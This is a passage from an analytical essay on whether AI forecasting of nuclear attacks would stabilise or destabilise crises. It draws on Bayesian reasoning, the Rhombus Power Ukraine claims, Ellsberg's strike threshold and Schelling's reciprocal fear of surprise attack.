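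Tournaments are a much worse guide to very small probabilities. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.04, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. If one forecaster puts the weekly chance of nuclear attack at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the first scores 0.000001 in a week without an attack and the second scores even less. A forecaster who had said "zero" every week since 1949 would have a perfect score. No tournament could tell the first two forecasters apart, but an alarm that is 100 times as likely when there is an attack as when there isn't would raise one forecast to about 9 per cent and the other to about 0.1 per cent.

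Habits that win tournaments could even do harm here. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38 per cent of the prize-winning bot makers in autumn 2025 stopped their bots from giving extremely high or low probabilities. That is sensible in a tournament, where one very confident mistake can cancel a season's gains. But if a bot could not go below 1 per cent, and an official used that figure as the prior for a nuclear attack, an alarm from the 95 per cent system would raise the official's estimate to about 49 per cent. If the true prior were 1 in 100,000, the correct estimate would be about 0.1 per cent.

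Many bot makers also correct their bots' probabilities by comparing earlier forecasts with what happened. If events that a bot rated at 90 per cent happened only 80 per cent of the time, the makers lower its later forecasts to match. They cannot do this for nuclear attack because they have no earlier forecasts and outcomes to compare.

Alexander lists another gap in conditional forecasts. A president wants to know how likely an attack is, and how likely it would be if the bombers dispersed or the two leaders spoke. Such forecasts are hard to test even in ordinary politics, because only one of the alternatives ever happens.

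Forecasting an unprecedented attack is still possible. People sometimes foresee one without using statistics, because they have learned of the plan. A more capable AI might draw better conclusions from an intercepted order than today's analysts would. Its accuracy would then depend mainly on whether the intelligence service had intercepted the order, and a good record of forecasting elections would be little help in judging that.

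### Did software predict the invasion of Ukraine?

The best-known claim that AI has forecast a major attack comes from Rhombus Power, which says its platform predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (2026), an investigation by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, collects several versions of the claim. In one, the company's chief executive, Anshu Roy, says the platform forecast the attack "months in advance almost to the day". In another, a letter to Ukraine's defence minister, he writes that it had been "accurate within 12 hours".

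The company also claimed to have predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the border between China and India, often weeks ahead. One of its advisers, the former Obama administration official Michèle Flournoy, said in 2023 that the company was helping to warn US authorities about movements of nuclear weapons "that often evaded detection in the past". That would be valuable if true, but detecting that a weapon has moved is different from forecasting its use.

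POGO reported that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it had advertised, based on interviews with former employees and officials, emails, and military assessments. A former vice president has also sued the company, alleging among other things that it mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products could do. A Rhombus spokesperson said an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to corroborate the former executive's allegations. These disputes are a reason for caution about the company's claims in general, but they do not establish that the Ukraine forecast was wrong.

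To judge the forecast, an outsider would need a dated copy, the probability that Rhombus gave, and a list of the other attacks it predicted at the time. The list matters most because it would show any false alarms. In the spring of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine but did not invade. The US secretary of state called it the largest concentration of Russian forces on the border since 2014, and Ukrainian sources put it at up to 80,000 troops, according to War on the Rocks, a website on national security. Software that treated every large build-up as a coming invasion would have been right in 2022 but wrong in 2021. If Rhombus's platform gave no alarm in 2021, that would be better evidence of skill than the date it got right.

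The claimed precision is also odd. Except by luck, the software could have named the day months ahead only if Moscow had already chosen it and then kept to it through the winter's diplomacy.

The CIA and Britain's MI6 also foresaw the invasion. An account in the Taipei Times (2026), based on interviews with more than 100 insiders, credits them with detailed and accurate insight into the Kremlin's war plans, although they wrongly assumed that Russia would quickly take over the country. Other European services refused to believe that the invasion was coming. So even if Rhombus's forecast was as good as Roy says, it would not show that AI could foresee an attack that human analysts would miss.

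### Errors an adversary can cause

The example at the start assumed that the error rates stay fixed. An adversary who knows about the system can change them.

Concealment makes the system miss more attacks, so a week without an alarm is less reassuring. That reassurance is what makes a good system so useful in a crisis, and concealment damages it most. Suppose the adversary hides its preparations well enough that the system catches only half of them. With a 5 per cent prior, a week without an alarm would leave a 2.6 per cent chance of attack. That is almost ten times the 0.3 per cent that the president's advisers would calculate if they still believed the system caught 95 per cent of preparations.

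Feints, in which an adversary pretends to prepare for an attack, cause false alarms. If feints raised the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent and the prior stayed the same, the chance of attack after an alarm would be 33 per cent. An adversary might stage feints to frighten the other side into concessions. It might also hope that after several false alarms officials would demand stronger evidence and so miss the real attack.

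Military exercises can have the same effect even if nobody means to deceive. Russia holds a large exercise each year, rotating among its four main military districts. The 2021 exercise, Zapad-21, was in the west, near Ukraine. Software trained on data from earlier exercises would have learned that troops usually go home afterwards.

Machine learning adds its own weaknesses. Horowitz and colleagues explain that an adversary can feed a neural network false data designed to make it misidentify what it is looking at. The network may do so with high confidence, so a high confidence score doesn't rule out deception. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues knew of no complete solution to this problem. An adversary could also tamper with the training data so that the system learns the wrong patterns from the start. In 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues still listed detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted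 data as a critical technical challenge.

Fabricated recordings and images are easier to produce than a feint with real submarines, and people outside either government can make them. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. Their only source is an article in the online magazine Modern Diplomacy. They do not name the commander or point to anyone who analysed the recording, so the story is best treated as unconfirmed. They also do not report that either government acted on the audio or images.

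A recording like that would be a hard test for a system that reads social media. If 10,000 accounts shared it within an hour, poorly designed software might count 10,000 pieces of evidence for a nuclear alert instead of one false one. Analysts could look for signs of the alert that are hard to fake, such as movement at missile bases. But if the clip frightened the other government into putting its own forces on alert, there would soon be real evidence of danger too.

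### When several systems agree

A government might try to guard against false alarms by buying three systems and taking an alarm seriously only if all of them raise it. If each has the error rates in the example and their mistakes are independent, all three will give a false alarm in only one in a million quiet weeks. Three alarms would then raise the probability of attack from a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 90 per cent.

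If the three systems always make the same mistakes, the second and third alarms add no information, and the chance is still 0.1 per cent. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, and nobody could measure where without a history of alarms in real crises. The president would hear "all three systems agree" whether or not the systems tended to make the same mistakes.

Systems can share an error in many ways. They may use the same satellite image or the same fabricated recording. Their makers may have built them on the same company's language model or trained them on the same histories of the Cold War. In ForecastBench, the models that copied the market would have agreed closely because they all repeated the same number.

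Makers of forecasting bots know about this problem. Most of the winners in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts, and *AI forecasting in 2026* describes teams that added a model because its errors differed from the others'. But adding more systems does not always help. In the summer 2026 tournament, Ben Wilson found that the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

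Makers of forecasting bots can find out which models make different mistakes by checking their forecasts on hundreds of questions with known answers. A government that wanted independent warnings of nuclear attack would have too few past attacks to do this. It would have to judge independence by how the systems were built, and in particular by whether they get their information from different sources. Using different sources would still not help much against an adversary who had deceived all of them at once.

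## When a forecast makes striking first look better than waiting

A president who believes an alarm and puts the chance of a nuclear attack this week at 83 per cent still has to compare the damage the country would suffer if it struck first with the damage it would suffer if it waited. In 1960 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, published a simple way to combine the probability with the damage.

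### Ellsberg's threshold

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave each superpower two options. It could strike, which meant an all-out nuclear attack, or it could wait, which stood for the best alternative to striking. The leader's choice depends on four numbers:

- q, the probability that the enemy will attack if the leader waits, as the leader sees it
- P, the value of peace
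- F, the value of striking first
- S, the value of suffering the enemy's first strike

(Ellsberg's own symbols for the last three were v11, v21 and v12.)

If the leader waits, there is a probability q of an enemy attack and a probability 1 − q of peace, so waiting is worth (1 − q)P + qS. Striking is worth F. Striking therefore looks better when

q > (P − F) ÷ (P − S)

The right-hand side is the strike threshold, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk". Suppose P is 0 and S is −100. If striking first is almost as bad as suffering an enemy first strike, so that F is −95, the threshold is 95 per cent. If striking first would spare the country most of the harm, so that F is −40, the threshold is 40 per cent. When a forecast puts the chance of attack at 83 per cent, a leader with the 95 per cent threshold waits and a leader with the 40 per cent threshold strikes.

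These numbers measure a leader's preferences, not deaths. F = −40 means the leader would be equally willing to strike first or to accept a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of suffering the enemy's first strike and a 60 per cent chance of peace. Another leader who expected the same casualties might put F at −90, because losing several cities already seems close to the worst thing that could happen. So nobody can calculate a real president's threshold from a count of missiles, and Ellsberg thought his framework was at most "a machine for asking useful questions". The formula is more useful for working out whether a new weapon or a lost battle would raise or lower the threshold.

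### What raises and lowers the threshold

A secure second-strike force raises the enemy's threshold. If most of a country's weapons would survive an attack, an enemy who strikes first will suffer nearly as much as one who waits. F is then close to S, and the threshold is close to 100 per cent. Ellsberg noted that if F and S were equal, Soviet leaders would have no reason to strike even if they were certain that the United States was about to attack. He recommended submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles, because these would survive an attack without doing much to improve an American first strike.

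Other weapons that looked like extra deterrence could also lower the threshold. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy them in a surprise attack, so the missiles would add little to the damage the Soviet Union would suffer after striking first. But they would make an American first strike more destructive. Suppose that before the missiles arrive, Soviet leaders put F at −60 and S at −80, which gives a threshold of 75 per cent. Afterwards they put F at −61 and S at −100, and the threshold drops to 61 per cent, so they would strike on weaker evidence of an American attack.

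The threshold can also fall without any change in nuclear weapons. Ellsberg mentioned that losses in a limited war, or an uprising at home, could make the outcome without nuclear war look worse. If a leader is losing a conventional war and P, the value of that outcome, drops from 0 to −30, a threshold of 40 per cent falls to 14 per cent. But if F is −95, the same drop lowers the threshold only from 95 to 93 per cent.

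The table repeats this calculation for four values of F, with S fixed at −100. The last column assumes a leader who initially puts the chance of attack at 5 per cent. It shows how many times more likely an alarm must be when an attack is coming than when none is for a single alarm to raise that estimate above the threshold.

| Value of striking first (F) | Threshold if peace is worth 0 | Threshold if peace is worth −30 | Strength of alarm needed (peace worth 0) |
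|---|---|---|---|
| −99 | 99% | 99% | 1,881 times |
| −95 | 95% | 93% | 361 times |
| −70 | 70% | 57% | 44 times |
| −40 | 40% | 14% | 13 times |

An alarm from the imaginary system described earlier is 95 times as likely when an attack is coming as when none is. That is strong enough evidence for the leaders in the bottom two rows to prefer striking first, but much too weak for those in the top two. This is why even an excellent warning system could rarely justify a strike against secure second-strike forces.

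Ellsberg's formula probably makes pre-emption look too attractive, because it gives striking first the same value, F, whether or not the enemy is about to attack. An enemy who is about to attack will usually have sent submarines to sea, dispersed its launchers and put its crews on alert. A forecast based on empty piers reaches the president after the submarines have gone. Suppose striking first is worth −40 against an unprepared enemy but −70 against a prepared one. Striking first then gains 30 if the attack was coming (−70 instead of −100) and loses 40 if it was not, so the threshold is 40 ÷ (40 + 30), or 57 per cent instead of 40 per cent. If striking a prepared enemy is worth −90, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. This correction matters less for a forecast based on an intercepted order, because the forecast might arrive before the enemy has moved anything.

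### What more information does to the decision

A forecasting system is calibrated if events it rates at 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other figure. A leader who trusts a calibrated system will become more worried after some forecasts and less after others, but on average will be as worried as before. With a 5 per cent prior, for example, the imaginary system raises the leader's estimate to 83 per cent in 5.7 per cent of weeks and lowers it to about 0.3 per cent in the rest, so the average is still 5 per cent.

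A leader's decision, however, depends on whether the estimate crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 40 per cent and a prior of 5 per cent, a leader who has no forecast waits. A reassuring forecast doesn't change that decision, but an alarm leads the leader to strike. So for a leader who would otherwise wait, a forecast can change the decision only towards striking.

In this example the forecast also makes nuclear war more likely. Without it, the chance of war that week is 5 per cent, all of it from an enemy attack. With it, there is a 5.7 per cent chance that the leader strikes and a further 0.25 per cent chance that the system misses an enemy attack, which raises the chance of war to 5.95 per cent. The increase comes entirely from false alarms, which account for one in six of the leader's strikes.

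Yet the leader has good reason to want the system. By the leader's own values, it cuts the average loss (not counting what the other country suffers) from 5 to about 2.5, because the loss is 40 if the leader strikes first and 100 if the enemy does. A defence ministry could therefore show correctly that a forecasting system would protect its own population, even if it weakened crisis stability.

All of this assumes that the forecasts are calibrated. The result is much worse in the case described earlier, where the system gives false alarms in 20 per cent of crisis weeks but the leader trusts the peacetime figure of 1 per cent. The system then raises an alarm in about 24 per cent of crisis weeks, and after each alarm the leader puts the chance of attack at 83 per cent when it is really 20 per cent. The leader's average estimate across all crisis weeks is now about 20 per cent, four times what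 it should be. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the leader strikes in nearly a quarter of crisis weeks, and four out of five of those strikes hit a country that was not going to attack. A leader who knew the true error rate would not strike, because a 20 per cent chance of attack is below the threshold.

### When better information prevents a strike

By contrast, a better forecast can make a first strike less likely when the leader is already past the threshold. Suppose the threshold is again 40 per cent. Rumours, troop movements and a crude warning system have led the leader to estimate a 45 per cent chance of attack, so the leader is going to strike. A better system then gives a forecast of either 95 per cent or 1 per cent. If it is calibrated, its forecasts must average 45 per cent, so it gives the higher figure about 47 per cent of the time. The leader strikes in those cases and waits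 in the rest, which reduces the chance of nuclear war from 100 per cent to about 47 per cent.

The effect of a forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the leader who receives it would otherwise wait or strike. Most would probably wait, since no nuclear-armed state has attacked another with nuclear weapons, so adding a forecast to an ordinary crisis seems more likely to cause a strike than to prevent one. But a leader who would have waited in the morning may be ready to strike by evening. A president who puts the chance of attack at 5 per cent may raise it to 45 per cent after hearing of an intercepted order, even without an AI forecast. A system that could show the order was only a drill would be most valuable at that moment.

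A reassuring forecast can prevent a first strike only if the leader believes it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects people to trust new military technology too much at first and then, after accidents and disappointments, too little. A leader might therefore strike on a false alarm early on, while later a leader who puts the chance of an attack at 45 per cent might ignore a sound forecast of 1 per cent and strike anyway.

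Ellsberg's two options also leave out much of what a president could do while waiting. Any step short of striking that makes an attack less likely or less harmful makes waiting more attractive and so raises the threshold.

### AI that finds hidden missiles and submarines

The same kinds of AI that could forecast an attack might also help carry one out. Horowitz describes how drones could constantly watch mobile missile launchers while software combined data from many sensors fast enough to follow them almost in real time. At sea, navies could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines have to use, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. A US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, set out to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people can.

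If a leader believed that such tracking worked, F would improve, because fewer enemy weapons would survive to retaliate. If F rose from −95 to −60, for example, the threshold would fall from 95 to 60 per cent. A leader with tracking but no forecast would still wait, because the prior is only 5 per cent. A leader who received an 83 per cent alarm but could not find the launchers would also wait, because the threshold would still be 95 per cent. A leader with both the alarm and the tracking would strike. People who assess forecasting and tracking separately could judge each harmless and miss the effect of combining them.

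Practical obstacles make it doubtful that tracking will get that far. Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to follow all the launchers at once across a large country and send their positions to the weapons while the launchers kept moving. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 13 kilometres in the 20 minutes before a missile arrived. Small underwater vehicles have little power and cannot easily send data through water, and watching the passages would take a huge number of sensors. The enemy would also be trying to hide.

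Horowitz adds that the risk would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons improved faster than most experts assume. AI has already done so. He cites a 2017 survey in which researchers expected, on average, that it would take about 45 years before AI could do mathematical research, and by 2026 it was proving long-standing conjectures. But progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how quickly submarine detection will improve, because detection also depends on the battery capacity of drones, which better software does not increase.

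Even with very good tracking, an attacker would have to fear some retaliation. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, about five would survive on average. At 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37 per cent, assuming the attacker's failures were independent. Whether a few surviving missiles would deter a president depends on how bad the president thinks losing a few cities would be. Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, noticed that American policy is inconsistent on this point. US leaders suggest that a single act of nuclear terrorism would be intolerable, but they keep forces configured for pre-emptive strikes on enemy weapons, which implies that they would tolerate some retaliation. A president who really found a single nuclear explosion intolerable would have a high threshold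 for striking first, even against a small arsenal.

### Which states would take risks with AI

Horowitz argues that the danger of AI in nuclear systems depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first hour may accept an unreliable system in exchange for speed, while one that is sure it could retaliate has little reason to. He suggests this may explain why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks, and why Russia, which relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker, has shown interest in carrying them on uncrewed submarines and bombers. He thinks North Korea, and even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation.

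If he is right, the riskiest systems would appear in the confrontations where the threshold for striking first is already lowest. A small, vulnerable arsenal lowers that threshold for a stronger enemy, which has less retaliation to fear. The weaker state knows this and wants warning as early as possible, so it is the most likely to deploy a forecasting system before anyone has tested it properly.

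Horowitz calls this an empirical question, and there is little evidence so far. He also suggests that even anxious states might hold back, because armed forces want systems that work and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. An autocrat who distrusts his officers might be more willing to automate, since he could then rely on fewer of them.

### Can a crisis be stable if striking first pays?

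Ellsberg took the probability of an enemy attack as given. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) therefore classed Ellsberg's work as decision theory, in which one person makes the best choice against assumed odds. In game theory, the analyst works out the enemy's behaviour from the enemy's own incentives. The distinction matters for AI because a forecast would provide the probability that Ellsberg had to assume, and the enemy whose behaviour it estimates is making a similar calculation.

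In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell modelled a nuclear crisis as a game and found that an advantage to striking first need not lead to war. He identified four general conditions that together make a crisis completely stable, even though each side would rather strike first than second. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several interacting factors.

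His book chapter *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009) relaxes the assumption that there are only two nuclear superpowers. With M superpowers, the crisis is still completely stable as long as the strike threshold is above (M − 1)/M, which is 67 per cent for three powers and 89 per cent for nine.

Simple arithmetic shows why a fraction like this might appear. Only one of three states can strike first, so their chances of doing so add up to at most 100 per cent. The danger to each state is the chance that one of the other two strikes first. Adding up the three dangers counts each state's chance twice, so the total is at most 200 per cent and the average at most 67. The three states therefore cannot all face a danger above 67 per cent, and if the threshold is 70 per cent, at least one of them has no reason to strike. Once the other two realise this, they have only each other to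 fear. By the same reasoning, one of those two has no reason to strike either, which leaves the last state with nobody to pre-empt.

But this works only if the three governments' beliefs are consistent with one another. Three separately built forecasting systems could all give 83 per cent on the same morning, putting each government above its threshold, even though the three estimates could not all be right. Powell's result is less reassuring if leaders rely on software that their rivals have never seen instead of understanding one another's incentives themselves.

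Other game theorists got less reassuring results, even without AI. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two enriched versions of an earlier model of escalation and found that the solution could switch from waiting to pre-emption, depending on the structure of the game and the values of the outcomes. This is consistent with Powell, who claimed stability only under certain conditions, but it means that somebody has to check whether a real crisis meets those conditions.

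Some states may deliberately make their own first strike look more likely. *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First* (Wagner, 1991) modelled plans to attack enemy nuclear forces as a way to convince the enemy that a strike was possible as a last resort. A forecasting system would have trouble telling such a signal from real preparation, because a signal that looked like a bluff would not convince anyone.

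A low threshold may have benefits. Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) presents a model in which the incentive to strike first makes conventional war much less likely, presumably because states avoid fights that could so easily turn nuclear. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many crises it prevents and how much more dangerous it makes the rest. Suppose a stable pair of states has ten serious crises in a century, each with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. The total risk is about 10 per cent. If instability frightened them into having only two crises, but each carried a 10 per cent risk, the total would be 19 per cent. If each carried a 4 per cent risk, the total would be about 8 per cent, slightly lower than for the stable pair.

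### Why pre-emptive wars are so rare

The political scientist Dan Reiter found very few pre-emptive wars in a 1995 study, though one might expect many if leaders struck whenever the danger passed a threshold. According to a Carnegie Council article, he counted only three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) also calls pre-emptive attacks "quite rare".

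*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) gives a larger figure than Reiter's. It estimated that 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. Lindley's data did not show how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate the two kinds. The two figures are compatible if most of those wars were preventive.

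The rarity of pre-emption fits Ellsberg's model quite well if thresholds are usually high. According to RAND, the attraction of striking first depends on how certain the enemy's attack seems and how large the advantage of going first would be. These are much the same considerations as Ellsberg's, but RAND includes political harm when it assesses the advantage. In October 1973 Israel decided not to pre-empt an Egyptian attack because the political harm would have outweighed a considerable military advantage. In Ellsberg's terms, the expected loss of foreign support lowered F and so raised the threshold. A country that launched a nuclear first strike because of a computer's forecast would surely lose far more support than Israel would have.

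A less comforting explanation is that leaders rarely had strong enough evidence to reach their thresholds. The US Department of Defense, in a definition that Lindley quotes, reserves "pre-emptive" for attacks based on "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent, which leaders almost never have. If doubt was what held them back, a system that produced confident figures of 83 or 95 per cent would remove that restraint, and the small number of past pre-emptive wars would be a poor guide to the future. Three cases are too few to settle which explanation is right. The 1973 decision is some evidence for the first explanation, but nuclear weapons were not the issue in RAND's account of it.

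Lindley found that the states that started pre-emptive or preventive wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, so military superiority does not seem to push states into these wars. He took the imbalance as a sign of desperation. This resembles the case in which P has fallen and the leader no longer has much peace to lose.

### Leaders who do not calculate

One objection to this arithmetic is that no president in a crisis will multiply probabilities by values, and the history of the theory gives that objection some support. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann saw the nuclear confrontation as a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. He therefore thought the only rational policy was to attack at once. Others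 in Washington also argued for attacking first, but they repeatedly lost the argument, including in the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. Field concludes that theories that assume rational, self-interested players offer little guidance on nuclear strategy.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, striking first is better than peace. If F, the payoff for striking first, were +10 in Ellsberg's model, the threshold probability of enemy attack would be −10 per cent, and the leader would strike even if the enemy were certain to stay peaceful. Ellsberg warned that nobody could assume leaders would prefer peace to a successful first strike. American and Soviet leaders never struck, perhaps simply because they did prefer peace. If so, von Neumann was wrong about what they wanted, but expected value may still describe roughly how they chose.

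RAND itself published a stronger version of the objection in Davis's *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989). Davis wrote short stories in which a leader plausibly ends up ordering a first strike, then compared them with psychological research on how people make mistakes. In most of the stories, desperation and fatalism led to the strike. The leaders felt compelled to act because they had come to believe that total war was inevitable and imminent, that the enemy was almost certain to go first, or that going second would be far worse than going first.

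The first two of these beliefs are about Ellsberg's q, and the third is about the gap between his F and S. Davis expected leaders under stress to form such beliefs by ignoring small probabilities, talking themselves into the option they already favoured, and resisting information that did not fit. Ignoring small probabilities could help after a reassuring forecast, because a leader might treat a 0.3 per cent chance of attack as zero and relax. It could be disastrous after an alarm, because a leader who treats an 83 per cent chance of attack as certain would strike even with a threshold of 95 per cent. That strike would be a mistake by the leader's own values, since the expected loss is 83 from waiting and 95 from striking.

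Davis saw some grounds for optimism, because political leaders rarely defer to technical military calculations, and many of them seek a range of advice and care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. But he doubted that leaders would always keep these habits under the stress of a nuclear crisis, or that commanders would share them if leaders delegated the decision. He wanted those who set requirements for nuclear forces to remind leaders constantly that even a first strike could not limit the damage enough for the nation to survive. A leader who accepted this would see almost no difference between F and S, and would have little to gain from striking even after rounding 83 per cent up to 100.

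## How each side's forecast changes the other side's behaviour

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so either could fire in self-defence. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two nuclear powers could end up in the same position. Ellsberg takes the chance of an enemy attack as given in his threshold, but in Schelling's problem that chance depends partly on what the enemy expects the other side to do.

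According to Wilson, by October 1957 US Strategic Air Command was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. The bombers would take off on an early warning and attack only if they received a further order. In April 1958 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether the Soviet Union might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch its own weapons. The same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined two bomber fleets that had both taken off on false alarms meeting over the Arctic, each taking the other as proof that a real attack was under way.

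### Why fear does not always compound

Schelling asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into war by small steps, and in his first model they could not. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being attacked by surprise −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He also gave each government a probability of attacking when it should not, through madness or error or because it secretly preferred war, and assumed both knew these probabilities.

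Suppose the probability is 20 per cent on each side. Waiting is then worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both governments wait. If the probability is 80 per cent on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice above 50 per cent. If both sides are below that, worrying about what the other side thinks adds nothing to the danger, because each government can work out that the other has no good reason to strike. If only one government is above 50 per cent, its rival will strike to forestall it, and that government will foresee this and deliberately strike too.

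Schelling noticed that a government can sometimes gain by losing its ability to surprise an enemy. Suppose its rival has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally. If the government could achieve surprise, it would strike, the rival would know this and strike as well, and both would get a payoff of 0. If surprise were impossible, the government would wait, and both could expect a higher payoff. Schelling concluded that it might be worth paying to improve the enemy's warning system. Today's proposals for sharing warning data are related to this idea. He compared the situation to two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault, so that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

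All this assumes that governments choose the better option and stick to it, which frightened people with guns may not do. Fear does compound if the burglar's hand shakes, because the householder becomes more nervous, the burglar notices, and the chance of a shot rises on both sides without anyone deciding to fire.

### Warning systems that make each other more sensitive

Schelling found that imperfect warning systems could lead even calm governments to attack, much as nerves can lead an armed burglar to shoot first. A government has to decide how much evidence it needs before it responds to a warning. If it requires less, it will miss fewer attacks but respond to more false alarms, and Schelling assumed that it might respond to a false alarm by attacking.

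When the danger of an enemy attack rises, it makes sense for a government to demand less evidence before striking. But this makes a mistaken attack by that government more likely, so its enemy has reason to demand less evidence too. These adjustments may shrink each time until the two systems settle, or they may grow. They shrink if the strength of one side's response to the other, multiplied by the strength of the other side's response to it, is below 1.

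Even then, both governments would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive. In the simplest symmetrical case, Schelling found that they would do best to have no warning systems at all, since false alarms would then be impossible. He saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because a system's sensitivity depends on how long officers will wait to be sure, which outsiders cannot see. The alarm level of forecasting software would probably be even harder to inspect, since an operator could change it in a moment.

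Schelling also allowed that a better warning system could make a rival more cautious. A country with such a system is harder to surprise, so a rival that attacked it by mistake would gain less and suffer more. The rival may therefore demand more evidence before attacking. Whether a new system starts a spiral thus depends partly on whether it is better at detecting real attacks or just quicker to raise an alarm.

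### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple equation, much cruder than Schelling's, illustrates how quickly fear can grow. Suppose each government's estimate of the chance of enemy attack is

a + b × the other government's estimate

Baseline fear, a, is the chance of attack a government would estimate if the other side were not afraid at all, and b is how strongly it reads the other side's fear as a threat. If a is 5 per cent and b is 0.5 for both governments, each starts with an estimate of 5 per cent. As each learns of the other's fear, its estimate rises to 7.5 per cent, then to 8.75, then to about 9.4. Each increase is half the previous one, and the estimates settle at a ÷ (1 − b), which is 10 per cent.

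| b | Estimate settles at | Effect of one extra point of baseline fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2 points |
| 0.8 | 25% | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 50% | 10 points |

If b in the formula is 0.95 or more, the estimates do not settle below 100 per cent. The formula has the same form as the Keynesian multiplier, in which b is the share of extra income that people spend. This similarity fits Wilson's account of where Schelling got his ideas about stability.

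At b = 0.9, 45 of the 50 percentage points come from each side's fear of the other's fear. The real chance of attack may be far below 50 per cent as long as both leaders wait. But a leader with a strike threshold of 40 per cent would attack, which would justify the other side's fear.

One government can lower both sides' estimates on its own. If it reduces its b from 0.9 to 0.5 while its rival's stays at 0.9, its estimate falls from 50 to about 14 per cent and its rival's falls to about 17 per cent. A government that buys more careful forecasting software would therefore make both itself and its enemy safer.

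### How AI could raise or lower b

Software can register every change at every naval base, day and night, including departures that a person might miss or decide aren't worth reporting. If it treats each change as a sign of attack, b will rise.

AI could also speed up the cycle. With a at 5 per cent and b at 0.9, the estimates pass 40 per cent in the sixteenth round. If each round takes a day, because analysts have to write reports and officials have to meet, diplomats have about two weeks to intervene. If AI cuts each round to an hour, they have less than a day.

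To lower b, the software would have to tell defensive alerts from preparations for attack. Suppose a country moves its mobile missiles out of their garages in 90 per cent of the weeks when it is about to attack, and in 80 per cent of the weeks when it only fears an attack. The move is then very weak evidence of aggression, and should raise the estimated chance of attack only from 5 per cent to about 5.6 per cent. But software trained on calm years, when the missiles left their garages in only 10 per cent of weeks, would raise the estimate to 32 per cent. A model could avoid this mistake if it accounted for what its own side had just done to frighten the enemy. Its developers would need access to their government's military movements and orders, which officials might be reluctant to put into an intelligence system.

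Some evidence suggests that AI can help here. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that analytic tools clarified activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis with India, which made officials less likely to mistake routine movements for preparations to use nuclear weapons.

### A loop between two systems

Suppose two nuclear powers, Blue and Red, each have a forecasting system, and neither wants a war.

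1. Red sends four of its six missile submarines to sea ahead of a storm. Blue's software detects the empty berths and raises its estimate of an attack within 48 hours from 5 to 12 per cent.
2. Blue's president disperses the bombers to other airfields, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all together.
3. Red's software has learned from past exercises that Blue disperses its bombers before practising a strike. It raises its estimate from 5 to 15 per cent.
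4. Red's leader orders the mobile missiles out of their garages, also to protect them.
5. Blue's software detects the missiles leaving and raises its estimate to 30 per cent.

Red moved its missiles in response to Blue's own bombers, so the move doesn't confirm the warning from the submarines. Blue's analysts might still tell the president that it does. They would be counting the same evidence twice, but the mistake is harder to spot than usual because the missiles really did move. Checking with another satellite would not reveal it, since every picture is accurate.

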